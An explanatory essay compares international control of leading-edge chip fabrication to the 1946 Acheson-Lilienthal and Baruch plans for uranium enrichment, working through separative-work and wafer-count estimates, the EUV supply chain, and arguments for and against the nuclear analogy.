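# Placing advanced chip fabrication under international control, on the model of uranium enrichment

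## What it means to reserve a stage of production for an international body

International control of chip fabrication is a proposal to place the factories that make the most advanced computer chips, or the machines those factories depend on, under a body that answers to many states. It is modeled on a 1946 American plan for atomic energy, under which an international authority would have owned every uranium enrichment plant and controlled the other steps that bring a state close to a bomb. Governments and companies would have kept the rest of the field. A step that only such a body may carry out is called a reserved stage. The largest AI systems need chips that very few factories can make, which raises the question of whether states should jointly own or control those factories.

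### Why inspection of national plants was not enough

At the start of 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic weapons, but it had declared, with Britain and Canada, that no single nation could keep a monopoly on them. In January the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on safeguards under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. One of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants set out their scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and offered the scheme as "a place to begin", not as a finished plan.

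The consultants started from the common idea at the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs, develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and admit international inspectors. After some weeks of study they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough. Much of the work towards a reactor is the same as the work towards a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful national plant would have to establish what its operator intended. Inspectors would have to do this at every stage of every path from ore to weapon, in a technology that was changing fast, and would need to know as much about each plant as the people who ran it. The consultants cited an estimate that one enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments. They doubted that able people would take such a job.

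The consultants gave more weight to politics. They argued that if rival nations each run plants that could be used to make weapons, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion is a motive to begin secret work. They added that inspectors challenge a country's good faith every day by questioning its officials and scientists. This was a judgement about how states behave, and the consultants had no inspection system to test it on. It does not depend on the figure of 300, for which they showed no calculation.

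The consultants' scheme still included inspection, but gave it a much smaller task. If only an international agency may mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, inspectors don't have to work out what a national plant is for, because its existence is already a violation. They thought a wholly forbidden operation would be much easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one.

### Safe and dangerous activities

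The simplest way to meet this need would have been an agency that owned all of atomic energy. The consultants rejected that too. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, they warned that a total monopoly would be hard to live under, would disrupt industry, and might turn supporters against the plan. They looked instead for the smallest set of activities that an agency had to reserve for itself.

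The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if the installation, as built or after "subtle alterations", solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. The operator's intentions did not affect the classification.

| Activity | Who could carry it out | Ground |
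|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Nations and private bodies | No contribution to a weapon |
| Small research reactors | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, in a form unsuited to bombs |
| Power reactors running on denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence and supervision | Some two or three years from diversion to a small number of weapons |
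| Mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International agency only | Source of the raw material |
| Enrichment by any known method | International agency only | Source of uranium-235 for bombs |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | International agency only | Source of plutonium for bombs |
| Research on atomic explosives | International agency only | Knowledge of weapons |

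Enrichment means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Most power reactors today need a few percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Enrichment counted as dangerous because a plant that produces material for reactors can also produce material for bombs, with fairly minor changes in how it runs.

The activities on the safe side of the table relied on denaturing, which meant adding something to uranium-235 or plutonium that made it unsuitable for a bomb but left it usable in a reactor. The additive could be removed, but the consultants expected this to take a large plant and considerable skill. Doubts arose almost at once. On 9 April, the Department of State (1946) press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called its leading scientists together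 to review how much safety denaturing gave. By June the American delegate to the United Nations was telling other governments that the public had overestimated it. The consultants had already written that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and they wanted an agency competent to redraw it.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

The proposed agency, the Atomic Development Authority, was to be a United Nations body with its own charter and an international staff. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stocks. It would also build and run all enrichment plants and all reactors that make plutonium. It would lease denatured fuel to national reactors but keep ownership of the fissile material, and the lease would give its engineers a right of entry. For suspected violations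 at sites the Authority had no right to enter, Barnard and colleagues suggested that it put a case to an international court, which could then ask the host government for access.

The Authority also had to do research, including on explosives. A body that only policed the field would soon fall behind it and fail to recognise a new way of making bomb material. For example, the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous and used vast amounts of power. The consultants thought enrichment would probably always require this, but wrote that "it is not a law of nature".

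The Authority's legal title to a plant would not stop a government from sending soldiers into it on its own soil, and the consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a state which seized those on its territory would face other states with similar facilities on theirs. The drawback was that the Authority would build dangerous plants in countries that had none.

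Control would come in stages, with raw materials first, industrial production next and explosives last. Under the plan, the United States could keep making bombs at the outset, and its government would decide later when to stop.

### The Baruch Plan and its rejection

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present an American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, kept most of the consultants' scheme. It loosened the demand for ownership slightly, to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, although the Authority would still own the fissile material. Its main addition was a system of penalties that states would fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without authority or seizing one of the Authority's plants,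 and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that the Council would have little time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The Soviet Union answered five days later. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history for the United States Congress, recounts that Andrei Gromyko proposed to begin with a convention that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months, with a system of control to follow. He defended the veto, and in July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The two governments disagreed about sequence as much as about sanctions, because the United States would give up its bombs only once control was working and the Soviet Union wanted them gone first. The Soviet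 Union abstained when the Commission voted on 31 December 1946, saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The history *The Manhattan Project* also cites its unwillingness to surrender the veto.

The Soviet papers give little support to the idea that the consultants' original version, which had no clause on the veto, might have passed. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable. Wu also faults the American side for relying too much on the technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

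Later arrangements left the dangerous plants under national control. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) counts President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, along with the two plans of 1946, among the earliest attempts at control. The programme led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium in their own plants if they accept IAEA inspection. This is close to the system that the consultants had judged inadequate. Groups of states have also owned enrichment plants jointly, with Urenco the best-known case, but enrichment has never been reserved for an international body.

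### Four tests for a reserved stage

The consultants never listed the conditions a stage must meet before an international body takes it over, but four can be inferred from their reasoning. Even in 1946, enrichment met some of them better than others.

A reserved stage has to be one that the dangerous product cannot be made without. The consultants were confident that control was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that the problem would have been vastly more difficult if there had been a prospect of extracting atomic energy from clay or iron. A state could make a bomb without enrichment by using plutonium, so the Authority had to control both routes and the ore that fed them.

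The stage must also be hard to replicate. For this, the consultants relied on the size and strangeness of the whole undertaking, from mine to bomb, which they said "should be impossible to hide". In another chapter, however, they conceded that a state might conceal even a vast effort. Whether a stage meets this condition therefore depends on the technology, and an enrichment process that was smaller or used less power would meet it less well.

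The sites must also be few enough to watch. Rich uranium ore occurs only under special geological conditions, and in 1946 the American enrichment plants were all at Oak Ridge. But the consultants' own plan for guarding against seizure would have increased the number of plants. They needed a small number of places where anyone could lawfully or feasibly do the work, all run by a single operator.

Finally, unauthorised operation has to be a warning in itself. The consultants wrote that if anyone but the Authority opened a mine, that alone was a "red light", and other states need not wait for proof of misuse. This depends on both technology that makes the operation visible and law that prohibits it. The treaty permits a national enrichment plant under IAEA inspection, so the plant's existence is not a warning, and inspectors must still determine what it is for.

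### The two production chains

Miners extract uranium ore, and a mill concentrates it into an oxide powder. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. The enrichment plant separates the gas into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a stream poorer in it. Modern plants do this with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. A factory makes reactor fuel from product enriched to a few percent uranium-235, and a weapons programme can turn product enriched to about 90 percent into metal for a bomb.

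A firm such as Nvidia first designs the circuits of an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models. Most designers own no factory, so they send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms have designed. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

The foundry makes the chips in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this cycle for each layer. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. For the finest layers, leading fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *How AI Chips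 Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, explains that Canon and Nikon of Japan compete in the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and gives it a label such as "5 nanometre". A smaller number means denser circuits, although it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. The most advanced nodes in volume production at a given time make up the leading edge.

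Most accelerators combine a finished processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Memory companies make these chips in their own fabs. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks close together on a shared base, so that data can pass between them quickly enough to keep the processor busy.

Server makers build the accelerators into machines, and a data centre links thousands of them together. A developer trains a model there by running an algorithm over a very large body of data. Engineers count the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes computing power as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. It calls computing power the most promising of the three to govern, because chips are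 physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models. It adds that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less computing power than the largest models use, and that controlling chips would do little to restrict those systems.

The consultants judged an installation by what it could make, whatever its operator intended. Applying that criterion to the chip supply chain is awkward, because it would class a leading-edge fab as dangerous even if its only orders were for phone processors. Much the same equipment can make the processor of an AI accelerator.

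## How far chip fabrication resembles uranium enrichment

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology disagree about whether the data centre or the fab corresponds to an enrichment plant. Only comparing the fab to an enrichment plant leads directly to an international authority over fabrication.

### Two versions of the comparison

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues use a diagram to compare AI training to uranium enrichment. On the nuclear side, mining yields uranium oxide, and enrichment turns it into low- or highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, fabrication turns raw materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Chips therefore correspond to uranium, and the fab corresponds to a mine and its mill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reuses the diagram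 to support an inspection agency for AI and an agreement on secure chips.

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues concede that the match is inexact. A chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, so they liken a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. By that analogy, a fab corresponds to a factory that builds centrifuges, although they do not take the comparison that far.

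*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, compares chipmaking with uranium enrichment because both need intricate processes and large resources. It proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It adds that the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

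| Nuclear chain | Training as enrichment | Chip as centrifuge | Fabrication as enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed material | Chips | Data | Silicon wafers and other materials |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre during a training run | Data centre | Fab |
| Enriched product | Trained model | Trained model | AI chips |
| Counterpart of the fab | Mine and mill | Centrifuge factory | Enrichment plant |

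If training is the dangerous step, an international body has to inspect, license or run the largest data centres and guard the trained models. It might also want to control the fabs. The 1946 plan reserved mines as well as enrichment plants for an international authority, because anyone with ore could supply a secret plant, and anyone with a source of chips could likewise supply a secret data centre. But even if the body owned the fabs, it would still have to oversee the data centres.

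If fabrication is the dangerous step, controls should apply to fabs and the companies that supply their machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures governments could take, including monitoring the construction of new fabs, restricting EUV machines and silicon wafers, and shutting fabs down in a way that others can verify. Inspectors could also confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays below an agreed number of chips. None of these measures requires a change of owner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself proposes export licences, site visits and chips that report their location. The case for joint ownership therefore needs a further argument, as it did for enrichment, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for inspections of national plants rather than joint ownership.

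### Separative work for one bomb

The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of the effort that enrichment takes. It rests on a function that assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to the fraction *x* that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises towards either pure isotope. Of the plant's two output streams, the richer is the product and the poorer is the tails. The separative work is the total value of the two outputs minus the value of the feed, where P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms:

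SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

A natural target for the calculation is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the figure allows for losses in processing and is not a critical mass. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as 20 percent uranium-235 or more, contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90 percent enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium.

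Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the figure that the Federation of American Scientists uses in *Separation Theory*. To make 27.8 kg of product, a plant that leaves 0.3 percent in its tails needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and discards about 6,035 kg. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,060 × 4.869, or about 5,400 SWU (5,360 if neither the masses nor the total are rounded first).

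A state that already holds reactor fuel needs far less enrichment work to make a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a plant can take uranium at 3 to 5 percent as feed and bring it to bomb grade by passing it through again in batches. The table shows how much work remains from several starting points. The figures are for a plant that strips enriched feed back to the natural concentration and reuses the remainder. The last column excludes the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

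| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of the work already done | Time in a plant of 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | None | 13 months |
| 3 percent | 1,080 kg | 1,650 SWU | 69 percent | 4 months |
| 5 percent | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 78 percent | 3 months |
| 20 percent | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 92 percent | 1 month |

Most of the work comes early because most of the unwanted material leaves early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the others. To go from there to 90 percent it has to remove only about 130 more, so the later stages handle much less material. (These counts ignore the uranium-235 lost in the tails.)

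The table also shows why nuclear inspectors consider enrichment capacity and stocks of reactor fuel together. Sastry and colleagues call enrichment capacity the key determinant of breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* measures an enrichment task by the uranium feed, the separative work, the electricity, and the number of centrifuges needed to finish in a given time. A state can therefore shorten its breakout time either by adding centrifuges or by starting with more highly enriched uranium.

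### Wafers for one training run

The corresponding calculation for chips starts from the size of a training run in FLOP:

accelerators = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because processors spend time waiting for data and for one another. Accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100 have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, each one performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 accelerators. If a fab gets 40 working processors from each wafer, it needs about 720 wafers to make them.

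Every input is an assumption, and the result moves in proportion to each of them.

| Assumption | Basis | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP per second | Roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed and halves the number of chips |
| 40 percent utilisation | A plausible figure for a well-run large cluster | At 30 percent, the run needs 38,600 accelerators |
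| 100 days | A convenient length for a long run | A developer willing to wait 200 days needs half as many |
| 40 good processors per wafer | A processor of about 814 square millimetres fits on a wafer some 60 to 65 times, so 40 implies a yield of 60 to 70 percent | At 30 good processors, the run needs about 960 wafers |

The count also leaves out the wafers for memory, the spares for failed accelerators, the experiments before a large run, and the chips that serve the finished model to users. A developer's total need is therefore much larger than that of one run.

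Comparing 720 wafers with leading-edge output requires an estimate of that output, because TSMC reports its revenue by node but not its wafers. The next table assumes 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month, a round number that is probably low for the 5- and 3-nanometre processes together. The middle row is about the size that outside estimates gave for Grok 4, a model the American company xAI released in 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures and later runs may be larger, so the last row is double the middle one.

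| Training run | Accelerators | Wafers | Time to produce at 100,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 720 | 5 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 3,600 | 26 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 7,200 | 52 hours |

Even if the assumed output is wrong by a factor of three, the industry makes enough chips for a 10^26 run in less than a day. An authority that owned every leading-edge fab would have to account for each month's wafers with an error well under one percent to be sure that nobody had equipped such a run. Diverted wafers would still be useless without packaging, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify agreements on AI, finds no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield. Anyone who diverted bare wafers would need another source of packaging and a source of high-bandwidth memory.

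Accelerators also differ from enriched uranium because they can be reused. A weapon uses up its 28 kg of uranium, but a developer that finishes a 100-day run can start another on the same 29,000 accelerators the next day. In this respect, the footnote's comparison with centrifuges is better than the comparison with uranium. A state's total accumulated capacity matters, including the chips already in use, but a fabrication authority can govern only additions to it.

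### Where the physical comparison fails

Ordinary businesses use the same chips that a dangerous AI project would use. Reactor fuel is also traded commercially, and the 1946 plan expected the Atomic Development Authority to supply it, so trade alone does not rule out reserving a stage of production for an international authority. But uranium enriched to 90 percent has very few civil uses, whereas companies buy accelerators by the thousand to run chatbots, recommend products and search for drugs. A fabrication authority would have to serve these customers at commercial speed and decide which orders to fill first when supply is short. Its mistakes would harm industries that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

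In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the comparison with enriched uranium, which Huang called "a lousy analogy". Huang argued that the same logic would justify restricting microprocessors, ordinary memory chips or even electricity. Patel replied that the United States already controls exports of the equipment for making the most advanced memory. Nvidia gains from selling chips, but Huang raised a fair question about where restrictions should stop, and the answer can't be derived from physics.

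Physics at least partly separates civilian uranium from weapons material, because uranium enriched to 5 percent cannot explode as a bomb, whatever its owner intends. Accelerators that serve a chatbot differ from those that train a forbidden model in how many the operator connects and what program they run, not in any physical property of the chip. A state with 5 percent uranium also still has to do 22 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb (see the enrichment table), in a plant that inspectors may be watching, whereas the owner of 29,000 accelerators has no manufacturing left to do.

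Any limit on chips therefore has to be a rule agreed among states. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let owners keep AI chips outside declared facilities only in groups with less capacity than 16 H100s, and would bar them from networking the groups or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would need almost 500 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit leaves a wide margin in case training comes to need less compute, but it also brings a very large number of small owners under the treaty.

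Nuclear limits are also partly a matter of convention. For uranium below 20 percent, the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235, while the calculation above shows that 29 kg in 5 percent material would be enough before losses. States have been able to accept an approximate figure because the physics behind it does not change. A figure for chips would need regular revision as hardware and training methods improve.

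Engineers could try to build the missing distinction into the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes changes to firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's hardware, that would let an accelerator connect only to approved partners or block training unless an authority permitted it. This resembles the denaturing proposed in 1946 and has the same weakness, that a capable state may undo it. The paper presents the firmware as a supplement to export controls and does not claim that it is perfectly secure.

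Chips also emit no radiation, which Sastry and colleagues say makes them harder to detect at ports and borders. They add that many nuclear inspection methods match radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the share of a third isotope, uranium-234, in uranium varies slightly from mine to mine and can help identify the source of illicit material.

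A chip's only identity is the one its maker gives it, such as a serial number or a cryptographic key, but makers can design that identity for tracking. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a chip could work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, which is often enough to identify the country it is in. This would not help with a chip that someone has disabled or modified. Unlike uranium, chips emit no telltale radiation. That matters little inside a fab, where inspectors can count wafers and finished chips, but it makes chips that have left the fab much harder to find.

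The remaining difference is that the harm comes from what people later do with a trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, can run it with much less computing power than its training took. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit of the nuclear comparison. Information about bomb design has often not been enough for a state to build a weapon, because it still needed the material. A person with moderate skill could use published weights to skip training, the most expensive step. A fabrication authority could therefore limit who trains the largest models, but it could not recall a model that someone had stolen or released.

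### The argument against a nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject the nuclear model altogether. They argue that AI is useful across the whole economy, that it has no input that states can deny to others, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree. They prefer to build on standards bodies and existing regulators, and cite the International Civil Aviation Organization as one example.

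The main dispute is over whether the countries and companies that lead in chipmaking can keep others from acquiring the technology. Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They acknowledge that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their parts of the chip supply chain, but expect that dominance to be temporary. Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and export controls strengthen those reasons. Slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

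Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both scarce because they are difficult to make. Kahn and Horowitz contrast technical knowledge, which people can copy, with nuclear technology, which they say depends on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials. That description of nuclear technology overstates how scarce the material is. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes only about six tonnes of natural uranium. The enrichment is harder. It takes 5,400 separative work units (SWU) and requires industrial skills that states have learned and can learn again. By one measure, chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their nuclear controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers,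 while some steps in the chip supply chain have a single company.

The more serious disagreement is about how long the concentration will last. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody can now build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. It expects that as limits on computing power tighten, hidden data centres will become hard for inspectors to find before hidden fabs do. This is a good reply to the fear of secret production, but it does not address the case Kahn and Horowitz have in mind, in which a large state stays outside the agreement and builds its own industry openly.

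Huang made that case to Patel in stronger terms, saying that China can make the chips itself and has enough energy to make up for older designs by connecting more of them. Patel answered that Huawei's 910C has about half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200, and that founders of Chinese AI companies say they are short of computing power. Both can be right. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so at Patel's ratio a 10^26 run would take between 58,000 and 87,000 of Huawei's chips, which is a real barrier only for a state that cannot produce chips in volume. Either way, a reserved stage would need China as a member, much as the Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union.

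Evidence of smuggling shows that sellers and governments lose track of chips after they are sold. Putting the fabs under an international owner would not by itself fix this, although the owner could make tracking a condition of every delivery.

Kahn and Horowitz observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a state's strategic position, whereas AI becomes more useful as its performance rises. They take this as a reason to drop the nuclear model, but it can also support limits on the quantity of chips. If value is continuous, a leak of a few thousand accelerators is a limited loss, and a regime can do some good even if it doesn't stop every leak. Patel similarly said he was concerned about any additional computing power, not one decisive threshold. This argument fails if some dangerous capability needs only a modest amount of computing power. Huang thinks China passed any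 such threshold long ago, though he offered no measurement of where it lies.

Hatz (2025) defends the analogy more broadly in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Hatz finds that researchers use the comparison for purposes that do not depend on close similarity. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view, it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. One of the works explicitly revives the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's idea of international control.

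This defence supports the study of nuclear precedents more than it supports a fabrication authority. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly from one field to another requires close similarity, and an authority modelled on the one proposed for enrichment is a direct transfer. It has to rest on the specific similarity between the two industries, which is that both turn common materials into a scarce product in plants that are hard to build and hide. The review also repeats a warning from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. An authority formed from today's leading fabs would have that problem from the start, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

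## How concentrated production is, and which step could be reserved

Three companies make leading-edge logic chips, the kind that compute rather than store data: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC is far ahead, with about 60 percent of all chips made by foundries and more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones in mid-2025, according to Clingendael. All three companies buy their EUV machines from ASML, which buys the mirrors inside them from a single German company. An international body could take over production of the chips, the machines or the mirrors, or the later steps of memory and packaging. The choice determines how easily a state could evade the rule and how much ordinary trade the rule would cover.

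### Who makes leading-edge chips, and where

TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. It told investors that 3 percent of its wafer revenue came from the 2-nanometre process, 30 percent from 3-nanometre, 33 percent from 5-nanometre and 11 percent from 7-nanometre (TSMC, 2026).

Many AI accelerators do not use the newest process. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and AMD's Instinct MI300 series use 4-nanometre variants that TSMC counts in its 5-nanometre generation. TSMC also makes the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. TSMC publishes no figure for its share of the accelerator market, but Clingendael cites an estimate that Nvidia alone has up to 84 percent of its market. TSMC's share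 of accelerators is therefore probably close to its share of leading-edge logic. The main accelerators made elsewhere are Chinese products such as Huawei's.

The table lists the main sites that run processes of roughly 5 nanometres or smaller.

| Company | Sites | Position |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan; Phoenix, Arizona | Makes most of the world's leading-edge logic, all of it to other firms' designs |
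| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea; a newer site at Taylor, Texas | A distant second among leading-edge foundries, and a major maker of memory |
| Intel | Chandler, Arizona; Hillsboro, Oregon; Leixlip, Ireland | Makes mainly its own processors and is seeking outside customers |

That is about ten sites, though a single site can hold several fabs. TSMC is expanding outside Taiwan. AZ Big Media reported in late 2025 that the company was close to securing a second large plot in Arizona and planned to bring 2-nanometre production there sooner. Such moves spread the plants among more governments, as the consultants of 1946 wanted for enrichment, but TSMC still owns them.

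Samsung and Intel sell far fewer advanced chips to outside customers than TSMC does, but their equipment is not far behind. Intel has already exposed more than a million wafers on High-NA, ASML's newest type of EUV machine, and plans to use it in production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Samsung plans to use it for memory in the same year, and TSMC plans to adopt it by 2030 or 2031. If an authority took over only TSMC's fabs, customers it turned away could go to Samsung or Intel, so it would need to control all three companies' fabs.

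### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

line width = k × wavelength / NA

The factor k reflects how well the fab controls the process. With a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25, and the table uses 0.3.

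| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Line width at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion, with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

The tightest lines in a 5-nanometre process are about 15 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but a fab that has only DUV machines must split the pattern of a single layer among several exposures, a technique called DUV multi-patterning. Every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield.

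Light of 13.5 nanometres is hard to produce and steer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes a source that fires lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, each about 30 micrometres across. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and a second, stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which a curved mirror collects and sends on.

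Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so the light travels through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Neil Hacker writes in *How ASML took over the world* that if one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its flaws would be measured in millimetres. The mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, where it changes the light-sensitive coating. The machine exposes the wafer one small field at a time while measuring the next wafer on a second table. The fab then develops and etches the pattern in other equipment.

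ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists the speed of the current standard model, the NXE:3800E, as 220 wafers an hour. If a machine averages half that speed over the year and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, it can handle roughly 4,000 wafers a month. At that rate, one machine could do the EUV exposures for the 720 wafers behind a 10^26 FLOP training run in five and a half days, and 25 machines could support the 100,000 wafers a month assumed earlier for the whole leading edge. The true number of machines is higher, because the number of exposures varies by process and older machines are slower, but it is still small enough for inspectors to keep track of each one. Because each machine can do so much, losing track of even one would be serious if the state that had it also had the rest of a fab.

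### Why ASML is the only seller

Much of the early research took place outside the Netherlands. VerWey traces this way of making chips to Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT, who presented results in 1986 to an audience that seemed to disbelieve them. Bell Labs and several American national laboratories took up the work, and Intel approved $200 million for it in 1992. In 1997, after budget cuts threatened the government programme, Intel led a partnership with the laboratories that spent more than $270 million over six years.

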